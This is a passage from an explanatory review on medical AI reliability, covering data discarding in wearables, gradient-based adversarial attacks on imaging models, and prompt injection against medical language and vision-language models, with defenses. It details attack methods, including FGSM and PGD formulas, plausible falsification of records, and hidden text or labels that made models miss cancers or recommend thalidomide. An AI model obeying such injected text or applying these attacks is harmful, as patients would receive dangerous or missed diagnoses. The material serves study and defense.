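Even when the guarantee holds, the single answers may be unreliable. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) applied the method to electrical recordings of the uterus. The prediction sets contained the true outcome close to 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them contained both outcomes and could not be wrong, so all the errors fell among the 27.3% that gave a single answer. If the overall error rate was 10%, about 37% of those single answers were wrong.

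Withholding the least certain predictions can still improve accuracy. When Bench kept only the most certain 75% of predictions on denoised signals, the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.85. However, among the recordings it was most certain about, the model misclassified every one with atrial fibrillation as free of it. Withholding uncertain predictions would not have removed any of these errors.

### What patients lose when devices discard data

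Studies often measure accuracy only on the recordings that a device keeps. For the patient, the share of all atrial fibrillation recordings that the device detects matters more:

$$\text{overall sensitivity}=\text{share of AF recordings kept}\times\text{sensitivity among those kept}.$$

If Mao and colleagues' quality model kept 66% of recordings with atrial fibrillation and a detector found 95% of those, the published sensitivity could be 95%, but the overall sensitivity would be 63%. If the detector could have found 60% of the rejected recordings, using them would have raised the overall figure to 83%. But it would also have raised false alarms on other poor recordings, so the better choice depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms each do.

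Discarding data does not always improve even a model's published score. *CAP* (2026) lists results for atrial fibrillation models on a public set of wrist PPG recordings, including two models from 2020. DeepBeat had an F1 score of 0.652 on all the recordings and 0.646 on the 28% that passed a quality filter. BayesBeat's score rose from 0.671 to 0.754 when a filter kept 54%. Both changes were well within the margins of error. The CAP model scored 0.883 without discarding anything, so using a better model raised the score more than filtering did.

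Unlike optical recordings, smartwatch ECGs fail when the wearer doesn't keep a finger on the watch. In *HEART-Watch* (2025), a dataset recorded with a Google Pixel Watch, the ECG was the only signal with weak or invalid windows. Walking produced the most, at 12.5%.

Quality checks usually remove the most data during activity. *Clinical performance of an atrial fibrillation burden tracking algorithm* reports that these checks generally removed 0% to 6% of the data, but removed 8% to 52% in one set of recordings from ECG clothing, with high losses during exercise such as running. *A Dual‐Modal Wearable PPG Smartwatch with AI‐Enhanced Correction* found more valid recordings at night than during the day. It also excluded 95 participants for poor signals, so its accuracy figures do not cover people whose watches record poor signals.

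Losing more data at some times of day than at others distorts estimates of how much time a patient spends in atrial fibrillation. Suppose a patient has two hours of it during 16 waking hours and none during eight hours of sleep. The true share is 8.3%. If a watch keeps 40% of the daytime data and 90% of the nighttime data, the share in the remaining data is 5.9%. Calculating the share separately for day and night and weighting each by its actual length would correct the error, provided that the watch loses daytime data at random. The losses are probably not random if exercise brings on the attacks.

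Oloko-Oba and colleagues describe a study that compared a wrist detector with an ECG patch worn for 14 days. A sizeable share of the wrist data was unusable, and the detector's estimated performance changed sharply under worst-case assumptions about what the unusable periods contained. Reporting the worst-case estimate alongside the main result would show how much the discarded data could change that result.

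A device can also notify the user that it cannot make a prediction. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* describes an Eko system that uses heart sounds and an ECG to detect a weakly pumping heart. If only the sound is poor, the system relies on the ECG. If the ECG is poor, it displays "poor ECG signal" instead of a result, and the clinician can try again. Oloko-Oba and colleagues recommend a similar rule for wearables. When the predicted risk is high but the signal is poor, the device should prompt for a new measurement or a different test.

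## How adversarial inputs change a diagnosis

Signal checks and abstention guard against accidental errors. An attacker chooses the error, so a reported attack is hard to interpret without its threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, wants and can change.

### What the attacker can access

An attacker with full (white-box) access has the model's parameters and can calculate how each part of an input affects the output. The developer's staff have this access, and so does anyone who downloads a model with public parameters.

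An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, point out that a cloud service that accepts uploaded images may give this access to any user, even one with a low-privilege account. The attacker has to work by trial and error, so limiting the number of queries makes an attack harder.

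In a transfer attack, the attacker calculates the change on another model, the surrogate, and then sends the altered input to the target. This can work because different models often learn similar features. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that such attacks become weaker when the two models differ in design or training data. Researchers call both query and transfer attacks "black-box", although a query attack may take hundreds of practice queries and a transfer attack may take none.

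An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is harder when there are many possible answers. If a model only chooses between "cancer" and "no cancer", the two aims are the same. Some attackers, such as someone selling a model, may instead want to exaggerate its accuracy. Li and colleagues cite work in which tiny changes to biomedical data made a model look much more accurate than it was. All these attacks alter the data given to a trained model, whereas data poisoning corrupts the training data.

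### Calculating the change from the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack for someone with full access. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write it as

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(h(x),y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, $y$ is the true diagnosis, and the loss $\ell(h(x),y)$ measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function reduces this to $+1$ if brightening the pixel raises the loss and $-1$ if darkening it does. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a budget of 1/255, or about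 0.004, allows each pixel to change by one level.

Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the model's parameters and lower the loss, while the attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

FGSM takes one step, using the gradient at the original image. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so the best direction at the start may be wrong by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

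$$x^{t}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t-1}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(h(x^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a pixel has moved more than the budget $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns it to the nearest permitted value. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. Ma and colleagues used 20 steps of $\epsilon/10$, enough for a pixel to cross its whole permitted range.

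PGD estimates the supremum in the earlier formula for adversarial error by searching for the worst perturbation, which it may not find. A model's accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against the worst possible attack with the same budget.

### Why tiny changes are enough

A linear model shows how changes too small to see can add up. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results to get a score. A 224 by 224 image has $n=50{,}176$ pixels. Let each weight be either $w$ or $-w$.

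The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. Each pixel then raises the score by $\epsilon w$, for a total of $\epsilon w n$. If chance decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, most of the effects cancel. The variance of the total is $n\epsilon^2w^2$, so its typical size is $\epsilon w\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of the two is

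$$\frac{\epsilon w n}{\epsilon w\sqrt{n}}=\sqrt{n}=224.$$

Suppose the score is the log-odds of cancer, $w$ is 0.01, and the model gives a patient a 73% probability. Random changes of one brightness level per pixel would typically leave the probability between 72.9% and 73.3%. Calculated changes of the same size could lower it to 28%. Random changes would typically have to be 224 times as large, or 88% of the range from black to white, to move the score that far.

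With unequal weights the ratio is $\sum|w_i|/\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, which is smaller. If only 100 pixels matter and they matter equally, the ratio is 10. For small changes, a neural network's output is approximately linear in the pixels, with the gradient as the weights.

This explains how a model can pass noise tests and still be vulnerable to attack. For an image of medium brightness, a one-level change corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 42 dB, which is far less noise than in the ECG tests described earlier, where the ratio was 6 to 14 dB. Ordinary accuracy tests can also miss the problem. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018), an early paper on attacks in medical imaging, argues that testing on a separate set of normal images reveals little about how a model handles unusual inputs, and uses adversarial examples as a benchmark instead.

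Resistance to attack is better evidence of resistance to noise than the reverse. If no change within the budget alters the diagnosis, no random change within it does either. Srinivasan, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome*, used FGSM on models that classify maps of brain connections, partly because they think sensitivity to attack may indicate sensitivity to ordinary noise. This is plausible, since larger weights increase both. But resisting FGSM does not prove that a model is robust to noise, because FGSM can miss damaging changes that a stronger search would find.

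### What counts as a small change

For images, the budget $\epsilon$ is a rough proxy for whether a change is too small to notice. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, say that a doctor might not notice a change of 2/255 at first glance, but that closer inspection could reveal it in a CT scan, where pixel values measure how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports on seven attacks at five budgets against four sets of medical images. Success rates did not track measures of how much the image had changed, so an attack that leaves more visible traces is not necessarily more effective.

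Some researchers also limit which part of the image an attack can change. In their attack on skin and retinal images, Li and colleagues alter only the lesion, because changes spread over the whole picture are easier to notice. They also try to preserve the image's texture.

A perturbation that jumps up and down from one sample to the next gives an ECG a jagged trace that no heart would produce. In 2020, Han and colleagues smoothed the perturbation so that neighboring samples moved together, and still fooled a neural network that detects rhythm disorders in single-lead ECGs. Smoothing leaves the attacker less freedom. If each group of ten samples has to move together, the attacker can make only 300 separate choices in a recording of 3,000 samples.

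Health records contain far fewer numbers than images. For a linear model with 91 variables, like the Toronto mortality model described earlier, the ratio between the effects of calculated and random changes is at most 9.5. An attacker can make up for this with larger changes, because staff usually have no original record to compare with the altered one. The altered values need to be plausible and consistent with each other, so systolic blood pressure has to stay above diastolic. A temperature changed from 37.0 to 38.3 °C is still plausible, and CHARTwatch's clipping would not affect it. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) applies the same idea to patients' answers and checks the altered answers against medical constraints.

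Falsified glucose readings also have to change at a plausible speed. Suppose a monitor reports a value every five minutes. A jump from 110 to 250 mg/dL between two readings would look like a sensor fault. A rise of 10 mg/dL per reading would reach 250 in 70 minutes and could pass for the effect of a meal. A forecasting model might then predict high glucose for a patient whose actual level had not changed.

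### Attacks with full access

Borra and colleagues cite a study in which a pixel change of 0.004 cut accuracy in classifying cancer images to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI. They do not give the accuracy before the attack. The study is *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, by Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021). The researchers trained three copies of a standard neural network to tell cancer from non-cancer, using 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. They then attacked each one using full access to the model.

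Ma and colleagues ran similar tests on models for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, with a budget of 1/255. The table shows accuracy in percent at a budget of about 0.004:

| Images | Study | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | Joel and colleagues | 75.4 | 31.1 | 25.6 |
| Mammograms | Joel and colleagues | 76.4 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| Brain MRI | Joel and colleagues | 93.6 | 43.0 | 6.4 |
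| Retinal photographs | Ma and colleagues | 91.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Chest X-rays | Ma and colleagues | 94.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | Ma and colleagues | 87.6 | 30.0 | 0.4 |

The MRI model seems to have ended with the lowest accuracy because it started with the highest, not because it was the easiest to attack. If an attack reverses every answer of a model that chooses between two options, the new accuracy is 100% minus the old one. That would give 24.6% for CT, 23.6% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI. These figures almost exactly match the reported results, so the attack seems to have reversed nearly every answer in all three cases. At a budget of 0.001, the MRI model still had an accuracy of 61%, compared with 42% for CT and 45% for mammography.

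Reversing every answer also turns the model's original mistakes into correct diagnoses. Joel and colleagues' attack probably pushed each model away from its own answer rather than from the true diagnosis. An attacker who knew the diagnosis would leave existing mistakes unchanged and could bring accuracy close to zero, as in Ma and colleagues' tests.

A fifth of the CT images needed much smaller changes, switching class at budgets below 0.0003, less than a tenth of a brightness level. When Joel and colleagues removed the most easily changed fifth of each test set, accuracy on the remaining unaltered images rose by 4 to 6 percentage points, which suggests that images that are easy to attack are also more likely to be misclassified without an attack.

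Tests like these favor the attacker, because researchers can feed altered pixel values straight into the model. An 8-bit file stores only whole brightness levels, so saving the image would erase a change of a tenth of a level. Ma and colleagues scaled their pixels from −1 to 1, so even their limit of 1/255 may have been only half a level. Some medical formats store finer differences, but an attacker who has to send a file through a hospital's normal systems may still need to make larger changes.

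### Attacks with queries alone

Dietrich and McShannon's study, published in November 2026, tested what an attacker could do without seeing inside the model. Their target was a neural network that outlines thyroid nodules in ultrasound images. They measured the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which compares the model's region $A$ with the radiologist's region $B$:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

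A value of 1 means the regions match exactly, and 0 means they do not overlap. If both regions have the same area, a value of 0.76 means 76% of each region overlaps the other.

The researchers attacked the middle frame of each of 31 video clips, with 500 queries per clip. One attack tried many versions of added speckle, the grainy texture natural to ultrasound images, near the edge of the model's outline and kept the most damaging one. The average Dice coefficient fell from 0.76 to 0.47, with drops of 0.04 to 0.78 for individual clips. A second attack altered the image's texture at selected spatial frequencies and lowered the average to 0.65.

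The search that produced these losses used the radiologist's outline to decide which version was most damaging, and a real attacker might not have that outline. The researchers suggest that an attacker without it could try to move the model's answer as far as possible from its first one, but they did not test this. They also did not ask radiologists whether the changes were visible. The speckle attack changed some pixels by as much as 0.27, about 70 times the budget in the table above. The paper does not report the effect of random speckle of the same strength, so some of the damage may come from the speckle itself.

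A generic attack with the same 500 queries lowered the Dice coefficient by only 0.01, but it also changed the image far less than the ultrasound attack did. It changed one pixel at a time, by 0.05, and the reported total size of its changes implies that it altered only about 34 of the image's 65,536 pixels. Dietrich and McShannon take the small drop as a sign that attacks designed for ultrasound are much more effective, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the attack's design from the effect of how much it changed the image.

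### Transfer attacks on medical vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer, such as a radiology report. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these models by transfer, using four public image encoders (networks that turn a picture into numbers other models can use) as surrogates. They left the medically important region alone and altered patches of background to move the encoders' output toward a false diagnosis. The attack also shifted the surrogates' attention, the weights that determine how much each region counts, toward the background. Li and colleagues' attack changed only the lesion, but an attack can also affect the diagnosis without touching the disease.

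The attack could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels on a 0–255 scale. A language model rated how far each new report departed from the original diagnosis while remaining plausible. On a set of 1,000 images, the average rating was 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL, two open general models, and 0.68 for a medical model, BioMedLlama-Vision. Ratings for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and another medical model, MedVLM-R1, were roughly 0.4 to 0.5. These ratings do not measure how often the reports were wrong.

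Smaller perturbations had less effect. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rating fell from 0.74 at 16/255 to 0.57 at 8/255 and 0.43 at 4/255. These numbers would be easier to interpret alongside the same judge's ratings of reports on images with random changes of the same size.

The paper overstates its results in two places. It says the attack nearly doubled the best earlier score on GPT-5, from 0.225 to 0.408, on a measure that combines the rating with image similarity. But its own table lists an earlier attack with a score of 0.33, so the improvement was about a quarter. The paper also calls the changes imperceptible, but three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images 3.5 out of 5 on average. On that scale, 3 means noticeable changes in an image that is still readable, and 5 means no visible difference from the original.

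In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against BioMedLlama-Vision. Ghosh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it led to an incorrect diagnosis. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses a similar measure for another transfer attack, tested on 100 X-rays divided among normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. If a model already misdiagnoses 30% of the unaltered images, an attack that does nothing would have a 30% success rate by this measure, unless the researchers left those misdiagnosed images out.

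### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues concluded in 2019 that medical image models are easier to attack than models trained on ordinary photographs. Their strongest attacks succeeded on medical images by changing each pixel by less than 1/255 of its range, while attacks on photographs often needed more than 8/255. But they took the figure for photographs from another paper, and it was for targeted attacks. Forcing a model to give one particular wrong answer out of many is harder than forcing an error when there are only two possible answers, so the eightfold difference is not a fair measure of how much more vulnerable medical models are.

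Joel and colleagues made a better comparison by using the same kind of network and the same attacks on medical and non-medical images. With PGD at a budget of 0.002, accuracy fell by 48 to 69 percentage points on the three sets of medical images (the paper's text gives a smaller drop for MRI than its table implies). It fell by about 4 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and by less than 0.1 points on handwritten digits. The tasks still differed in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. A 3 may differ more from an 8 than a malignant nodule does from a benign one, which would make it harder for a small change to the image to cause an error.

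Konz and Mazurowski controlled for more of these differences. They compared seven sets of radiology images with four sets of ordinary images, including CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Every task had two classes, and every image was 224 by 224 pixels. They trained the same six network designs on both groups, with the same numbers of training images. FGSM typically raised the loss more for the medical models.

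They propose that the reason is "label sharpness", a measure of how similar two images can be while having different labels:

$$\hat K=\max_{j,k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert}.$$

With labels of 0 and 1, $\hat K$ is 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. It was typically about 2.5 times as high for the medical sets, so their closest pairs were much more alike. This makes sense because a small tumor can change the label of a breast scan while leaving most of the image the same, whereas a cat and a truck differ almost everywhere. A model that separates very similar images has to change its answer over a short distance, so an attacker needs to alter the image less.

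Label sharpness explains only part of the difference. Its correlation with the rise in loss ranged from 0.18 to 0.77, depending on the network and the budget. Medical and ordinary images differ in many other ways, any of which could contribute to a correlation across both groups. Ma and colleagues mainly blame networks that are too large for simple medical tasks. Konz and Mazurowski's results suggest that network size isn't the whole explanation, since the same networks lost less on ordinary images even when those tasks also had only two classes.

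The claim therefore has good support for radiology images, at least for one-step attacks on models trained on no more than 1,750 images. The evidence is less clear for other medical images. Konz and Mazurowski found that images of skin lesions often fell between radiology and ordinary images. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the skin model withstood FGSM better than the chest X-ray model, with an accuracy of 30% compared with 2%, but the model for retinal photographs did no better than the X-ray model.

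## Hidden instructions in the inputs of medical language models

An attacker can mislead a language model with ordinary words, without calculating any change to an image's pixels. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction.

### How data becomes an instruction

A medical language model usually receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and some patient data, such as a discharge letter. Software joins these into one sequence, and the model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. A doctor would find it odd if the letter contained an instruction to write a reassuring summary, but the model may comply.

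An attacker needs a gradient or many queries to calculate an adversarial perturbation, but needs neither to inject text. The perturbation usually means nothing to a person, whereas injected text may be readable, or the attacker may hide it in tiny type, faint lettering or a file's metadata. The same sentence can work on many models because they all follow instructions in ordinary written language. Some injected text contains no instruction, only a false claim such as an invented guideline. Researchers often call this prompt injection too, and it is harder to filter out than an instruction.

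In direct injection, the user types the malicious text, such as an instruction telling a hospital chatbot to disregard its rules and reveal other patients' diagnoses. In indirect injection, the text comes from a source that the model consults while helping an innocent user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) stresses that this source has no legitimate authority over the model. The attacker never has to contact the model, because it is enough to place text in a web page, email, document, database record or connected tool's output, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds imported clinical notes to this list.

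### Altered conversations with patients

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In the 12 scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to recommend anything from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Each model went through each scenario three times with a prompt injection and three times without.

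The researchers' software added the injected text to the patient's second message, which asked for treatment. In milder scenarios the text adapted to the patient's situation, and in most of the dangerous ones it cited invented studies or guidelines. The attack counted as successful if the model's next recommendation was unsafe or contraindicated. This happened in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 controls. Every attack on two of the models succeeded, while Claude 3 Haiku resisted six attacks, including all three involving thalidomide. The bad advice was still present two turns later in 69% of attacked conversations.

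The paper gives the success rate in the most dangerous scenarios as 33 of 36 attacks, or 91.7%. But it lists five such scenarios, which makes 45 attacks, and only three of those attacks seem to have failed. The correct figure is probably 42 of 45, or 93.3%, which the paper reports for the next level of harm.

In October 2025, the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario on larger models, this time adding the hidden text to the patient's first message. The attack worked in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It never worked in the controls. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate of about 50%.

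These experiments assume that an attacker can change messages on their way to the model, for instance with a malicious browser extension. Such an extension could probably also rewrite the answer on the patient's screen, so even a model that resisted every injection would not fully protect the patient. An attacker who can only plant a document has less control, because the system may never retrieve it.

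### Text hidden in cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether hidden text could make a model overlook a tumor. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. They put the injected text in the written question, in the image itself or in the image shown before it. The controls were the same images without injected text. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer:

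| Model | No injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint lettering worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but not on the Claude models. With faint text, Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the cancers, fewer than it missed without any injection, so the text probably had no effect.

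This attacker needs access to the image or the question before the model receives them. Clusmann and colleagues note that hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists, sometimes on unprotected discs. The attacker does not need to know which patients have cancer, because text that makes the model call every scan healthy harms only those who are ill. All 18 images showed cancer, so the study could not show whether injection also causes false alarms.

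### One word on a skin image

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, used a simpler attack on newer models. In April 2026 they gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 magnified photographs of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles. Every diagnosis had been confirmed under the microscope. They then added one word stating the opposite of the true diagnosis in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata or in both. They showed each version to each model three times.

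Without the added word, the models were right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With it, accuracy was 0% in seven of the nine combinations of model and method, and 0.6% and 1.9% in the other two. The models' stated confidence rose slightly on average. They gave the same wrong answer in all three rounds for at least 98% of the images, so asking again would have falsely reassured the user.

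The word was a label rather than a command, so the models may have treated it as evidence from whoever took the picture. A doctor might also give some weight to a label, but these models seem to have ignored the lesion almost completely.

Güler and colleagues call their result an upper bound because the attacker knew every diagnosis and always wrote the opposite. If an attacker who did not know the diagnoses labeled all 52 images harmless, a model that always followed the label would have an accuracy of 50%, only about 10 points below normal, but would miss all 26 melanomas. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 16 of them on the unaltered images.

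### Why these percentages are not real-world rates

The chance that an injection harms a patient is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{text reaches model})\times P(\text{bad answer}\mid\text{text})\times P(\text{someone acts on it}\mid\text{bad answer}).$$

The experiments estimate how often a model gives bad advice once a conversation has been altered, not how often attackers alter one. If attackers altered one conversation in 100,000, the model gave bad advice in 94% of those, and half of the patients followed it, about one conversation in 210,000 would lead to harmful action. The attack rate and the share of patients who follow the advice are invented for illustration. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) make the same distinction in *MPIB*, a set of 9,697 medical test cases. Every case of indirect injection in the set includes at least one poisoned document, so the results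 measure how often models give harmful answers once such a document has been retrieved.

### Misleading text without an attacker

Misleading text can also get into a model's input by accident. Güler and colleagues list diagnoses left on screenshots of teaching cases, labels that software adds when it exports an image, left/right markers, and old file names. A label burned into the pixels stays there when someone copies the image into another patient's record. The X-ray models for COVID-19 described earlier learned to use such marks during training, but a vision-language model can read a label it has never seen before and treat it as accurate.

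Leftover labels may be correct more often than not. If test images carry the right diagnosis, a model that reads the label will look more accurate than it is.

Text that resembles normal equipment output can also mislead models. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on surgical videos with an added false statement, styled as information from the recording device. On ten clips that showed bleeding, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 80% to 50%, as much as with an obvious overlay. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%.

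Written records carry the same risk. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study published in February 2026 in which nine language models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes. A model could also repeat a doctor's honest mistake that had been copied from one note to the next.

### Newer models

Developers have since reported that newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The medical experiments described here did not test these newer models, so the attack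 success rates they found may not apply to current models.

The improvement may not extend to false medical claims, because a model can learn to ignore commands in a web page and still accept a false statement in a medical record. Opus 4.8 already did well in the Gray Swan test, yet the slightly older Opus 4.7 adopted the wrong label on nearly every skin image.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by adding one false sentence to each of 10,932 medical questions. The sentence supported a wrong answer but did not tell the model to choose it. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4, at the medium reasoning setting, changed 36% of its correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at the high setting, changed 65%. False claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline, misled the models most.

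Some of these changes may have been reasonable. Clinicians and other reviewers who checked a sample of the questions judged that the original answer was still correct after the added sentence in only 84% of cases. Models did much better when the added text included a true statement supporting the right answer, with an average accuracy of 70.5%.

### Separating instructions from patient data

The most direct defense is to mark which text the model should obey. A developer can put markers around the patient's record, warn the model not to follow instructions inside it, or repeat the real task afterwards. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested these and other defenses on 591 exam questions about patients. They added one passage to each case in favor of a wrong answer, using eight kinds of attack. The system under attack, MDAgents, assigns each case to one model or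 to a team of models that discuss it. The table shows how often the attack changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice, for two underlying models:

| Defense | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 61% |
| Markers around the record | 28% | 62% |
| Warning to ignore instructions in the record | 19% | 61% |
| Task repeated after the record | 26% | 56% |
| Model trained to obey only trusted instructions | – | 55% |
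| Software that finds and removes injected text | 15% | 24% |
| Checking judgments against the patient's findings | 4% | 7% |

Using several models together did not protect consistently against injected text, because every model received the same text. Software that removes the injected text worked better, but it looks for instructions and flagged none of the false claims in two other sets of tests, including Zhou and colleagues'.

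The last row shows Sakib and colleagues' method. They noticed that after a model had followed an injection, it rejected the injected text 84% to 89% of the time when asked to check it against the patient's findings. Their method therefore labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. If any judgment supports the system's answer, another model checks all the judgments against the findings alone. The software deletes those that fail, and the system answers again.

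The defense can also delete good advice. Adding a true expert opinion to each case raised the Qwen system's accuracy from 89% to 98%, but with the defense, accuracy was 93%. On the hardest questions, the defense lowered accuracy with true expert opinions from 83% to 52%, because the checking model lacked the knowledge to confirm them. An attacker who rewrote the text up to five times after seeing the answers still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. The defense also accepts the findings as true, so it would not detect a falsified laboratory value. It may work differently on real patient records, which are longer and messier than exam questions.

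### Limiting tools and checking the answer

Restricting a model's tools limits the damage when an injection succeeds. Goh and colleagues recommend giving a model only the permissions its task requires. For example, an assistant that writes discharge instructions could draft a change to the medication list, but a clinician would have to approve it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises developers to check every action against what the user is allowed to do. These limits can prevent a model from changing a record or sending data to an attacker, but not from writing a misleading summary.

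A hospital can also check recommended drugs with a separate program that applies fixed rules about doses, interactions and pregnancy. Injected text cannot change these rules. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested malicious instructions alongside real patient notes. The separate program would address one of these attacks, which raised the share of GPT-4o's answers that recommended a dangerous drug combination from 1% to 61%. But other attacks in the study reduced vaccine recommendations from 88% to 6% and raised CT scan recommendations from 64% to 90%, and neither change would necessarily break a drug rule. A rule about pregnancy also fails if the record does not show that the patient is pregnant.

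Clinicians who review only a model's output can miss what hidden instructions made it leave out. Hauke and colleagues injected text into discharge letters and medical images so that an open model, Gemma 3, omitted the patient's disease. Two physicians who read only the answers flagged almost none of the omissions, because nothing in a fluent, reassuring summary shows that something is missing. Comparing the summary with the original letter could reveal the omission, but would take up much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

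The researchers had more success with the model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. One program translated these numbers into plain language, and another model looked for signs of manipulation in the translation. This method detected 94 of 100 omission attacks on discharge letters, compared with 3 of 100 using the answers alone.

The detection method worked poorly against a subtler attack that made the model recommend nifedipine, a common blood-pressure drug. In one version, the model recommended the drug in all 50 answers without mentioning any instruction, and the method detected only 7 of them. A program that checks recommendations against drug rules would also accept nifedipine for a patient with no contraindication. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which hospitals usually lack when they use a commercial model over the internet.

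## Defenses against adversarial perturbations and the likelihood of attack

Unlike a prompt injection, an adversarial perturbation contains no words for software to look for. Developers can train a model to withstand perturbations, or try to detect and remove them. A hospital can also make it harder for anyone to alter the file.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers attack the training images but keep their correct diagnoses. Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

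$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Developers approximate the maximum with PGD, the iterative attack described earlier. For each batch of images, they attack the current model and then adjust its parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions. This changes the model, so they need a new attack for the next batch.

Adversarial training is slow. With ten attack steps per batch, it requires 11 gradient calculations instead of one. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, estimate that it takes 5 to 10 times as much computing as ordinary training.

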